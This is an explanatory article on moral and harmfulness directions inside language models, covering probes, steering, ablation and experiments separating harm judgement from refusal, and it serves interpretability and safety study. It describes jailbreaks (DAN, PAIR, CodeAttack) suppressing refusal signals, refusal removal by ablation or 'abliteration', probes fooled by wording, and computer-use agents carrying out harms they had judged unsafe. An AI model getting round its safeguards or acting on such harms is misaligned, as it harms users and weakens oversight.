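# What a moral-valence direction in a language model means for monitoring and steering

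## What is a moral-valence direction, and what could it be about?

A moral-valence direction is a vector inside a language model that separates morally bad content from morally acceptable content. Researchers can measure how far the model's internal state extends along this vector, and the resulting number tends to be higher for a request to forge a prescription than for a request to explain one. The vector also affects the model's behaviour. For instance, adding it while the model runs may make the model refuse more often, and removing it may make the model refuse less. People who build safeguards could use the vector to flag dangerous requests, push a model toward or away from some behaviour, or inspect which standards the model picked up in training. Whether it suits any of these uses depends on what the number measures, which may remain unknown even when the vector separates the content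 and changes behaviour.

The tools for finding and testing such vectors come from mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal computations as well as its answers.

### Activations, directions and scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand of them. This list is called the activation, hidden state or residual stream, and is usually written h. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a running sum. Each layer adds its output to what is already there, so the activation at any depth equals the token's initial encoding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Researchers can therefore intervene on a model by adding a vector of their own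 to the activation, just as a layer adds its output.

A direction is a vector v in the same space as h. The commonest way to get one needs nothing beyond averaging. A researcher collects texts that have some property and texts that lack it, runs both sets through the model, records the activation at one layer and one token (often the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything), and subtracts one average from the other:

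v = mean(h | bad content) − mean(h | acceptable content)

This is the difference-of-means direction. Dividing v by its own length gives it length 1, which keeps the later formulas tidy. The score of a new text is then the dot product

s = h·v

that is, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. A high score puts the text on the bad side and a low score on the acceptable side, and a threshold somewhere in between turns the score into a verdict.

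A probe does the same job with a little training. The usual linear probe computes a probability σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the vector w and the constant b until the probabilities match the supplied labels. The vector w is again a direction.

Neither recipe is specific to morality. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) takes differences of means for several contrasts: moral against neutral texts, requests the model refuses against requests it answers, and moments before an approving judgment against moments before a disapproving one. These give moral directions, a refusal direction and a judgment direction, and the paper finds that refusal and moral judgment are separable. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) builds a good-versus-bad direction from short first-person passages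 about states such as contentment and dread, a contrast that does not involve wrongdoing. In each case the direction is named after the property a person used to sort the texts, but the model may sort them by a different one.

### Steering and ablation

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets how hard the researcher pushes along v, and its sign sets which way. If v has length 1, the push changes the score by exactly α. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this formula to directions for broad moral concerns to test whether they play a causal role in behaviour.

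Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

If v has length 1, the score after ablation is h·v − (h·v)(v·v) = h·v − h·v = 0, and the part of h at right angles to v doesn't change. Every text then has the same score, so the model can no longer use differences in that score between texts.

All of this assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the first place, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. In its strong form, an activation is roughly a sum of features, h ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is the direction of one concept and each a is the strength of that concept in the text at hand. Putting this sum into the formula for the score gives

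h·v ≈ a₁(φ₁·v) + a₂(φ₂·v) + …

So the score is a weighted sum of every feature that is not at right angles to v. Many researchers suspect that models represent more features than their activations have dimensions. If so, the features cannot all be at right angles to one another, and some mixing is hard to avoid. The score along a direction labeled "wrongness" may therefore depend a good deal on other features.

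### Five readings of one score

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation, the internal item that carries information, and its content, what the information is about. The vector v is a vehicle. We can find it by averaging and print its entries, but its content is harder to determine, and there are at least five plausible candidates.

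On the self-prediction reading, the score measures whether the model is about to refuse. If a user asks how much of a common painkiller is safe for a dog, and an overcautious model is about to refuse, the score would be high even though the question isn't immoral.

On the wrongness reading, the score measures how wrong or harmful the content is, regardless of what the model then does. For example, if a user asks for a letter that will trick an elderly aunt into signing over her savings, the score would be high even if the model writes the letter.

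The direction may not be specific to morality. On the general-evaluation reading, the score measures how good or bad something is by any standard. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) gives examples of non-moral judgments: skipping a safety check is unwise, interrupting a speaker is rude, and a mural can be ugly. If this reading is right, an ugly mural scores toward the bad end, as theft does.

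Under the preference reading, the score measures how much the model favours something in the role it is playing. Suppose a model is told to act as a ruthless used-car dealer and is asked to write an advertisement that hides a car's accident history. In that role it favours the task, so the score falls toward the acceptable end, although the advertisement is as dishonest as it would be in any other role. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) lists three marks of an evaluative representation: it predicts what the model prefers, it shifts when the model's evaluation of a task shifts, and steering along it changes the model's choices.

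Finally, the score might depend mostly on cue words or sentence form rather than on what the text is about (the wording reading). For example, a photographer might ask for the best way to shoot a bride and groom after dark once somebody has killed the lights. On this reading, "shoot" and "killed" are enough to raise the score.

A single prompt usually fits several of these. Liga and colleagues discuss the unfinished sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model might complete with "justified" or "wrong". The sentence concerns a moral matter, calls for a judgment of somebody's conduct, and contains the word "morally". An internal component that changes the answer could be responding to any of the three. A request to help with the theft would add two more possibilities, since a model may be about to refuse the request and may also disfavour it.

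*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) illustrates this old difficulty with a dog that causes an internal state in an observer. The dog causes the state by way of a pattern of reflected light and an image on the retina, and it is unclear why the state should be about the dog rather than the light or the image. In a language model, a comparable chain runs from the words of a request, through its purpose and the model's evaluation of it, to the upcoming refusal. The five readings take the score to be about different parts of this chain.

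What a state is about determines what counts as a mistake. When a horse in bad light triggers an observer's dog state, the observer has made an error if the state is about dogs, but not if it is about dog-like shapes. Likewise, the high score on the painkiller question is a false alarm if the direction represents wrongness, but accurate if it represents the model's prediction that it will refuse, because the model did go on to refuse.

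### Why ordinary data leave the meaning open

The problem can arise even in a hypothetical model whose activation has just two coordinates, (w, r), where w is 1 if the content is wrong and 0 if it is not, and r is 1 if the model is about to refuse and 0 if it is about to answer.

Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a researcher who gathers a quick sample will get refused harmful requests, at (1, 1), and answered harmless ones, at (0, 0). The difference of means is (1, 1), and dividing by its length gives v = (1, 1)/√2. The score is then 1.41 for every harmful request in the sample and 0 for every harmless one, which separates them perfectly. But the sample contains no harmful requests that the model answered and no harmless ones that it refused, and the choice of direction matters a great deal for these.

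| Request | Activation (w, r) | Score along (1, 1)/√2 | Score along w alone | Score along r alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless, answered | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, answered | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless, refused | (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |

The letter to the aunt and the question about the dog both score 0.71. This is the midpoint between 0 and 1.41, the natural place for a threshold, so the direction doesn't classify either one. Any direction (a, b) with a + b positive separates the original sample just as well, including the pure wrongness direction (1, 0) and the pure refusal direction (0, 1), so the sample gives us no basis for choosing among them.

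Neither a larger sample of the same kind nor one of the standard safeguards for probes would distinguish the three directions in the table. Barez and colleagues describe this safeguard, a control in which the researcher also trains the probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. A large difference shows that the probe found structure in the activations and did not merely memorise its examples. All three directions would pass, because each corresponds to a real but different structure.

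The direction need not mix harm and refusal equally. Suppose the model represents refusal with larger values, so that r is 3 for a coming refusal. The refused harmful requests now lie at (1, 3), and the direction becomes (1, 3)/√10. A harmful request that the model answers scores 0.32, below the midpoint of 1.58, while a harmless one that it refuses scores 2.85. The direction is very nearly a refusal detector, even though the researcher sorted the sample by harm and got perfect separation.

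A few exceptions in the sample don't fix this either. If the coordinates are again of equal size, and the model refuses 80 per cent of the harmful requests and 10 per cent of the harmless ones, the two averages are (1, 0.8) and (0, 0.1), and the difference is (1, 0.7). An answered harmful request now scores 0.82 and a refused harmless one 0.57, which is better, but refusal still makes up a large part of the direction. In general, the difference is (1, p − q), where p and q are the refusal rates among harmful and harmless requests. Refusal drops out only if the two rates are equal, which won't happen by accident in a model that has had any safety training.

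The same arithmetic that applies to wrongness and refusal also applies to wrongness and threatening words, to moral badness and every other kind of badness, and to what is wrong and what the model disfavours in its usual role. The two members of each pair tend to appear together in the texts that are easiest to obtain.

### What monitoring, steering and auditing require

How much this matters depends on how the direction is used. Barez and colleagues treat monitoring, steering and auditing as separate applications. For monitoring, they stress methods that scale and stay robust; for steering, precision and low compute use; and for auditing, a high rate of catching real problems. These applications also differ in what must be true of the direction.

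A monitor that flags requests for human review needs a score that goes up with whatever the operator wants to catch, on the kind of traffic the monitor will process. The score doesn't have to cause anything, just as a barometer can help a sailor predict storms without causing them.

Steering requires a direction that changes the target behaviour when added to the model's activations, preferably without disturbing much else. For an engineer who wants fewer needless refusals, a vector that reliably reduces them is enough, even if its score is a poor detector and nobody knows what it represents.

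These two demands can favour different vectors. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) explains that a direction can detect a concept well by exploiting variation that correlates with the concept, even if the model is easier to change along another direction. A good detector also gives less weight to coordinates that are noisy within each group. Suppose the coordinates of the two-number model vary independently from text to text within each group, with variance 1 for w and variance 4 for r. The average difference between the groups is still (1, 1). But the best linear detector, under the textbook assumption of bell-shaped groups with the same spread, divides each part of that difference by its variance, which gives (1, 0.25), so it relies mostly on wrongness. If the later layers act only on r, the most efficient push is (0, 1), which changes only refusal.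 The monitoring and steering vectors would then differ, even though both came from the same texts.

A value audit requires more than either, because the score has to measure what the auditor says it measures. The audit aims to find out which values a model has, meaning the standards and priorities that shape its choices across many tasks. An auditor might report that a model represents defrauding pensioners as wrong, and cite high scores on a few hundred examples of fraud. This is a claim about what the model represents. If the score instead predicts refusal, the claim can be false even if every number in the report is correct. The auditor will have learned that the model refuses requests for fraud, which they could have found by reading its answers.

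### Why prediction and steering together are still not enough

A direction may predict wrongness and change behaviour without representing wrongness. The argument that it does represent wrongness is that a direction that predicts wrongness carries information about it, and that the model uses a direction that changes its behaviour. *Representation in large language models* (2025) presents reasoning of this kind with an example from grammar. If an internal state encodes parts of speech, removing it should make the model worse at identifying them, and that change is good evidence that the state represents them.

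Inferring what a direction represents from the behaviour it changes works best when only one candidate content would explain that behaviour. If changing the direction disrupts a model's use of nouns and verbs, the direction probably mainly concerns grammar. Refusal has more possible explanations. A model may refuse because a request is wrong, because it disfavours the request in its current role, or because an alarming word triggered a habit. The vector may also represent the coming refusal itself. Nearly all of these readings predict that adding the vector will change the refusal rate, so observing that change does little to distinguish them.

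In one version of the two-number model, A, the later layers refuse whenever r is high and ignore w, while in another, B, they refuse whenever w is high and ignore r. Steering a harmless request at (0, 0) along v = (1, 1)/√2 with strength √2 moves the activation to (1, 1), and both models refuse. Ablating v from a harmful request at (1, 1) moves the activation to (0, 0), and both models answer. The vector works through refusal in A and through wrongness in B, but prediction, steering and ablation succeed in both, so no result so far shows which of the two models is being tested.

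Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) give a general version of the argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Adding a small push αv to the activation changes the model's output by approximately αJv, where J is a table of how sensitive each output is to each coordinate of the activation. If some vector u has no effect on the output, so that Ju = 0, then v + u steers just as v does, because J(v + u) = Jv. In model A, wrongness is such a vector. Adding (0, 1), (1, 1) or (5, 1) to the activation for a harmless request produces the same refusal, though the first vector contains no wrongness and the last is mostly wrongness. The proof covers only pushes small enough for the approximation to hold. Within that range, many different vectors can produce the same steering result, so someone who finds one of them should be cautious about saying what it represents.

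Ablation has a similar weakness. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, imagines a model that writes the same fact y twice, as (y, y), and a probe that uses the first copy. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y), so a new probe could still find the fact. If the later layers relied on the first copy, the model's performance collapses. If they relied on the second, performance does not change, even though the model depends completely on the fact. A large effect therefore does not show that the information is gone, nor does the absence of an effect show that the model didn't use it. Williams and colleagues report a related objection from the philosopher Harding, who argues that even removing one direction after another fails to distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from confounding content.

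The causal evidence is still useful. When steering works, it rules out that the score is a by-product with no influence on anything. Barez and colleagues accept successful steering as evidence of causal influence but say it doesn't explain the mechanism. They add that a direction that steers refusal may not be the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

A developer who has found a vector that predicts and steers therefore needs to know which of the five readings is true of it, and whether that reading is good enough for the intended job.

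## How can experiments separate judging a request harmful from being about to refuse it?

To tell whether the score tracks a request's wrongness or the model's upcoming refusal, a researcher needs harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, both of which are rare in ordinary samples. A score that tracks wrongness will be high for the answered harmful requests and low for the refused harmless ones, while a score that tracks refusal will show the reverse. Neuropsychologists call this kind of test a dissociation. When a patient has lost one ability and kept another, they take it as evidence that the two rely on different mechanisms.

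Suppose the score has been rescaled so that answered harmless requests average 0 and refused harmful ones average 1, and that it is a weighted sum, aw + br, where w is 1 for wrong content and r is 1 for a coming refusal. Those two groups determine only the total, a + b = 1. An answered harmful request then scores a, and a refused harmless one scores b. A pure wrongness direction gives 1 and 0, a pure refusal direction gives 0 and 1, and an even mixture gives one half for both. The two values should add to 1. If they don't, something other than wrongness and refusal is affecting the score.

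Harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses are quite likely to make a measure of judged harm look like a refusal detector, because they aren't a random sample. The harmful requests it answers tend to be mild or well disguised, and the harmless ones it refuses tend to look alarming. Suppose a score measures only how harmful the model takes a request to be. The score will be low when the model answers because it missed the harm, and high when it refuses because it mistook an innocent question for a dangerous one. A refusal detector would produce the same pattern.

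When a model refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one, a score that still tracks the request's actual harmfulness is hard to explain as a prediction of refusal. If the score matches the model's behaviour instead, it could be predicting refusal, or it could reflect the model's mistaken judgment of the request. The researcher has to intervene on the model to tell which.

### Four kinds of request at two tokens

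Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using chat models including Llama2, Llama3 and Qwen2. Software wraps each request to these models in a template, which includes a few special tokens after the request to mark the end of the user's turn. When Zhao and colleagues deleted those tokens, the models refused harmful requests much less often. The tokens add nothing to the request itself, so refusal apparently depends partly on what the model computes while processing them.

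This suggested reading the activations at two places, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the template text that follows the instruction. The model has access to the entire instruction at both places.

Zhao and colleagues then collected all four combinations of harmful or harmless and refused or accepted, using plain requests without jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The refused harmful and accepted harmless requests served as reference clusters. For each exception, the researchers asked which cluster it was closer to, with a measure along these lines:

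d = cos(h, refused harmful cluster) − cos(h, accepted harmless cluster)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A positive d means the request is grouped with the refused harmful requests.

At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to the cluster of refused harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to the cluster of answered harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, the same requests grouped by the model's behaviour rather than by harmfulness, so answered harmful requests lay with answered harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues also tested the neighbouring tokens and found that, averaged over the middle layers, the last token of the instruction was the only one at which both kinds of mismatched request fell on the side that matched their harmfulness in every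 model.

Misjudgement could explain the finding at the end of the prompt, as Zhao and colleagues point out. Their finding at the end of the instruction makes that explanation less plausible. The activation for the same request was on the correct side a few tokens earlier, so the model would have to judge the request correctly and then lose that judgement while processing the template.

Punctuation could confound the results at the first position, the last token of the instruction. An activation depends heavily on its token, which here might be a word, a question mark or a full stop. If the harmful requests mostly end in a word and the harmless ones in a full stop, the harm direction will partly reflect punctuation. Exceptions from the same collections would have the same endings, so they would seem to cluster by harmfulness. A good replication would therefore give every request the same final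 token.

### The reply inversion task

The same clusters yield two directions. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the harmful and harmless averages at the end of the instruction, and the refusal direction is the corresponding difference at the end of the prompt. Their cosine similarity in Llama2 is about 0.1, according to Zhao and colleagues' conference slides, so they are nearly at right angles.

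Yet adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request made Qwen2, Llama2 and Llama3 refuse it. The refusal rate therefore can't distinguish a direction that triggers refusal directly from one that leads the model to refuse by making the request seem harmful.

Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it call for different words. Their solution, the reply inversion task, turns the request into something for the model to assess. The prompt states what a user wants to do, asks "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that judges the request harmful should now produce a word it normally uses when it agrees to help. The two accounts of what a vector does then predict different answers:

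| Request | Answer without steering | If the vector makes the request seem harmful | If the vector promotes refusal words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Certainly | No |

Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly". Subtracting that direction from a harmful request about a bomb changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer for harmless requests at "No", but in the bomb example it also changed "Certainly" to "No". Taken literally, the model was then denying that a bomb could cause harm, which is a strange effect for the refusal direction to have if it represents wrongness.

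The harmfulness result is the more convincing of the two because the same vector has opposite effects on wording in the two tasks. It makes the model refuse a request for a cake recipe, but answer "Certainly" when asked whether the cake could cause harm. A vector that only promoted refusal words or only promoted agreement would produce just one of these effects, whereas an increase in how harmful the model judges the request to be would explain both.

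### Does "No" count as a refusal?

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* uses "refusal" in two senses, as a commenter called jamies noticed under its authors' summary on the forum LessWrong. In the ordinary steering experiment, a reply counted as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "Sorry", but in the reply inversion task the refusal rate was the share of "No" answers. A model that answers "No" has answered the question rather than refused to. On this view, the refusal direction failed to produce a refusal in the inversion task, which might undermine the claim that it controls refusing at all. The commenter accepted that the result for the harmfulness direction was unaffected.

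Zhao confirmed that the figure showed the "No" rate and said the prompt deliberately limited the model to two words so that the two directions would push toward opposite answers. Zhao wrote that the name "refusal direction" is mainly functional. Steering along it can lead the model to decline or to produce another word with the sense of refusal, depending on the context, and the effect may be shallower than what jamies called a true refusal. It remained an open question whether models have any concept of declining beyond a habit of producing certain words. Zhao expected mixed results without the two-word limit. The steered model might ignore the question and decline, or it might still answer with something like "No".

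Zhao and colleagues conclude that adding the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm mostly unchanged, because the model still answers "No" when asked whether harmless requests are harmful. But if the vector promotes the word "No", the model would give the same answer even if the vector also made those requests seem harmful. A fairer test would use answers unconnected to refusing, such as the letters A and B, and swap their meanings halfway through. The current task shows that the refusal direction affects refusal-like wording, but provides much weaker evidence about whether it affects anything else.

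Later work gives some support to the idea that these directions carry a good deal of information about wording. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) examines Gemma-2-9B-IT, which refuses dangerous requests in different language from requests to reveal its system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions. Intervening on the associated components can change the style while the model still refuses. Style and the decision to refuse are therefore at least partly separate, and counting stock phrases may confuse the two.

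Another limitation of the reply inversion task is that the model is questioned directly, and it may form a judgement when questioned that it never forms while carrying out a task. *SEAM* (2026) compares the two situations in agents that operate a computer through its screen. When acting, the agents carried out 18 to 51 per cent of the harms in the test, and 81 to 89 per cent of those were harms to which they had answered STOP when asked about the same pages. Agents that ran without written reasoning failed to mention the fact that made the action harmful in 98.8 per cent of their harmful runs. Agents with written reasoning often noted the conflict and confirmed the action anyway. Similarly, a judgement of harm that steering brings out under questioning might not affect what the model does when it is asked for help.

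### Results from newer models

The two directions also appear in several newer model families. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extracted them from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with the same two token positions, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, and found the same structure in five families altogether. How separate the directions are depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B they are closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly at right angles by layer 27, so a researcher who looked only at layer 12 might reasonably conclude that harmfulness and refusal were one thing. The alignment at layer 12 is in slight tension with the original clustering result, which came from an average over middle layers, although the cosine between two directions and the position of a few unusual requests are different measurements.

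Two vectors taken from different tokens might point in different directions simply because the tokens differ. To check for this, Chua and colleagues also extracted a second pair of harm and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's replies. At layer 27, the harm direction from the prompt lined up with the one from the reply, and the two refusal directions lined up with each other, but harm and refusal were nearly at right angles, a pattern that position alone would not produce.

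Successful jailbreaks produced new exceptions. DAN, which tells the model to play an unrestricted character, left the harm score high and lowered the refusal score. PAIR, which rewrites the request until the model complies, lowered the harm score and left the refusal score high. CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, lowered both. DAN fits the original account well, because Zhao and colleagues had also found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal and leave the harm signal large. They built a detector called Latent Guard on that basis. PAIR fits less well. The model answered despite a high refusal score at the end of the prompt, which shows that the refusal direction predicts refusal imperfectly.

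Reblitz-Richardson extended the comparison to GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. At the end of the instruction, the harm score separated harmful from harmless requests by about five standard deviations, and the harm direction had a cosine of 0.16 with the refusal direction extracted at a later token. But when both directions were extracted at the end of the instruction, their cosine was 0.977. The two contrasts use overlapping requests, so at a single token they give almost the same vector. A high cosine is therefore expected whenever harm and refusal directions are extracted from one token of ordinary data, regardless of what the model represents.

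Reblitz-Richardson also repeated the reply inversion experiment. Steering along the harm direction flipped 33 per cent of the replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it flipped 23 per cent at first, but none in a stricter version that fixed the size of the push and used a random direction as a control. In that version, steering along the harm direction moved the replies slightly toward "safe". The random control matters because a large enough push in any direction can disturb a model's answers. The causal evidence from newer models is therefore much weaker than the evidence from clustering and geometry.

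It is hard to induce a judgement of harm without also causing a refusal. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that when steering made Qwen2.5 and Mistral interpret a request as harmful, the models refused in more than 93 per cent of cases. The two signals may be distinct but so closely linked that one nearly always triggers the other.

Another approach is to look for a harm signal in models that rarely refuse. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, separated harmful from harmless intent with a linear direction in all 12 models tested, using 100 labelled examples of each kind. Some were base models, which have had no safety training, and others were "abliterated" models, whose refusal behaviour had been removed. A score that only predicted refusal would have little to predict in either. The abliterated models may still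 contain part of the refusal mechanism, since an edit that stops refusals near the end of the computation may leave earlier steps intact. This concern doesn't apply to the base models, which were never trained to refuse.

Experiments can also compare languages, because models often answer requests in rarely used languages that they would refuse in English. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tests 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each language, and uses one harm direction both to score the prompts and to steer the model. It concludes that the model still represents these requests as harmful but fails to refuse them. The harm labels come from the benchmark and the refusal labels from a separate judge model, so errors in judging refusals don't affect the measurement of harm.

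The two signals can disagree even on a single prompt. *SafeDepth* (2026) studies a system that skips some layers to save computation. A probe at layer 16 detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.946 (the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one), but refusal could still depend on whether a later layer ran. The probe identified a request to write a fake news report as harmful, yet the model refused when layer 21 ran and did not refuse when that layer was skipped.

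Some results in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) do not fit this account. Removing a general refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68 to 20 per cent, but the model's representations of needlessly refused requests lay among those of requests it had answered. Zhao and colleagues found the same arrangement at the end of the instruction, but at the end of the prompt, where refusal directions usually come from, needlessly refused requests lay among other refused requests. Perhaps needless refusals depend on task-specific directions, which a direction built from harmful requests misses.

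The best place to look for refusal also varies between models. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, selected the layer and template token at which ablation worked best in each of 12 small models. The best token was the first of the seven they tried in seven models, and the last in only two. A refusal direction from one pretraining run also had almost no effect in another run on the same data until the researchers rotated it to fit the second model. A replication therefore has to find both directions separately in each model, and a null result from vectors or positions borrowed from another model means very little.

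### Harmful, immoral, objectionable

These experiments give good reason to doubt that every direction separating harmful from harmless requests predicts refusal. At least some models have one signal for harmfulness and another for refusal. The two can vary separately, and the harmfulness signal often still indicates harm when the model complies.

That signal may not be moral. The reply inversion task uses a question about whether a prompt could cause harm, and the answer might be yes for a prompt about mixing cleaning products, even if nobody intends anything wrong. Breaking a promise to someone who has died may be wrong without harming anybody. A model could learn to recognise the subjects that safety training covers, such as weapons, fraud and poisons, and pass every test in this section without representing wrongness itself. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions can differ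 between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. The single harmfulness direction may therefore be an average over several kinds of danger.

Reblitz-Richardson measured the overlap with morality more directly, by comparing the harm direction with a small set of directions that separate morally loaded stories and statements from neutral ones. In GPT-OSS-20B, about 85 per cent of the harm direction lay outside the space spanned by those moral directions. The overlap was still several times larger than expected by chance, so harm and morality are related in the model. The 85 per cent figure depends on which texts define morality, and a broader collection might capture more of the harm direction.

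A model can recognise that a request is harmful without refusing it. In *Knowing without Acting*, the researchers disabled the attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) responsible for refusal, then added the harm-recognition vector at up to 20 times its basic strength. The harm signal grew very strong, but refusals did not increase at all. In these models, refusal depended on components that the researchers could disable while leaving harm recognition in place.

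## Could the direction track wording, or goodness of every kind?

A direction that doesn't predict refusal may still represent something other than wrongness, such as alarming wording or goodness and badness in general. The harm signal in base models was good evidence against the self-prediction reading, but it doesn't help rule out these two, because a model can learn about both from ordinary text without any safety training.

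### Sentence form and harmful content

In an informal experiment posted on a forum, a researcher tested the effect of sentence form with 20 sets of four sentences. One set contained requests for tutorials on making a bomb and on making a candle, plus two matching statements about what bombs and candles are and how people can construct them. The researcher ran all 80 sentences through nine models, from DistilGPT-2 with 82 million parameters to Llama-3.1-8B, and scored them along a single direction in each model. The measure of effect size was partial eta squared,

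η² = variation due to the factor / (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

which runs from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.638 for sentence form and only 0.083 for harmful content. In 77 per cent of the sets the harmless version scored higher than the harmful one, the opposite of what a harm score should show.

However, the direction came from pairs of reply openings such as "I can't" and "Of course", none of which describes anything harmful. So the experiment shows that a direction built from refusal wording detects harm poorly, which fits the earlier evidence that refusal directions carry a good deal of information about wording. The experiment is much weaker evidence about directions built from harmful and harmless requests.

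The researcher tried to answer this objection with a second direction, built from the differences between harmful and harmless requests of the same form. Content then had an even smaller effect, 0.006, compared with 0.613 for form. But this direction came from principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most. The standard version first subtracts the average vector, which here is the average difference between harmful and harmless requests. If the researcher used that version, the subtraction may have removed the harm direction that the analysis was meant to find.

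The scores also came from activations averaged over the whole sentence, which favours sentence form. These models read from left to right, so "make a bomb" and "make a candle" produce identical activations until the final word. Changing the last word of a nine-word request can therefore alter only about a ninth of the average, whereas turning the request into a statement changes nearly every word. The two factors aren't quite independent either, since a request for bomb-making instructions is more dangerous than a remark that bombs exist. Sentence form can clearly dominate a score, but comparing 0.638 with 0.083 probably exaggerates its influence.

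### Probes trained on harmful requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes that researchers had proposed as safety detectors track wording. They trained each probe to separate a collection of malicious prompts from a collection of ordinary instructions or questions, and each was at least 98 per cent accurate on new prompts from the same collections. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the malicious prompts to remove the harm but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread".

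All the rewritten prompts were harmless, but the probes classified only 8 to 37 per cent of them correctly and flagged the rest as malicious. When GPT-4o paraphrased the same harmless content into other sentence forms, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 per cent. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original task.

The training data again lacked harmless prompts phrased like the malicious ones. The probes' failure shows that they relied on wording, but the models may still represent harm somewhere else. Wang and colleagues argue that they do, because the models labelled at least 96.5 per cent of prompts correctly when asked directly whether each was safe. But that test used the original prompts, which can also be classified well by counting words. A fairer test would have included harmless prompts phrased like malicious ones.

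Better training data help, up to a point. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. For example, it pairs a question about killing a Python process (a running program) with one about killing a person. Each test used a type of prompt that the probe hadn't seen. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 in four base models, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.73. The probes must have used information that the text classifier couldn't get from spelling and vocabulary.

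The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on OR-Bench, a collection by other authors that includes benign prompts written to sound harmful. The probes scored 0.67 to 0.84, and the text classifier scored 0.64. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the benign prompts that sounded harmful and at most 3 per cent of ordinary instructions. Even probes trained on matched words therefore partly track wording, and how much they do depends on the model and the test.

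### The 14-model study

If wording doesn't fully explain the score, a general sense of good and bad might. Liga and colleagues tested both explanations together in 14 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by only a few words, where one phrase is better than the other. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 of these pairs, and 227 met the standard the researchers had set in advance.

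Of these, 80 pairs are moral, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Another 107 involve other kinds of norm: greeting or avoiding the host of a party (etiquette), inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip (prudence), trimming or hacking a hedge (aesthetics), and verifying or trusting a surprising statistic (evidence). The last 40 are descriptive and don't involve anyone's conduct, such as a harvest after steady rain or after severe drought. The annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the other-norm pairs 0.2.

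Each phrase appeared in two main frames, one ending in "is morally" and the other just in "is". Two example sentences came before each frame, one calling a day at the beach good and the other calling a flat tyre bad. The model's verdict was the total probability it gave to 14 approving next words, such as "acceptable" and "right", minus the total for 14 disapproving ones. A pair's gap is the difference in verdict between its two versions.

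Liga and colleagues had already picked out ten attention heads in each model that seemed to matter for moral verdicts, using separate pairs that ended in "is morally". To test them, the researchers ran the worse version of a new pair and copied in one head's output from the better version. The resulting change in the verdict is that head's effect, and dividing its size by the total for all heads gives the head's share:

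share of head h = |effect of h| / sum of |effects| over all heads

The three candidate explanations predict different patterns:

| What the heads respond to | With "morally" | Without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content | Larger share on moral pairs than on other-norm pairs | Same pattern |
| Judgment by any norm | Equal shares on moral and other-norm pairs, smaller on descriptive pairs | Same pattern |
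| The word "morally" | Equal shares on all three kinds of pair | Little share on any of them |

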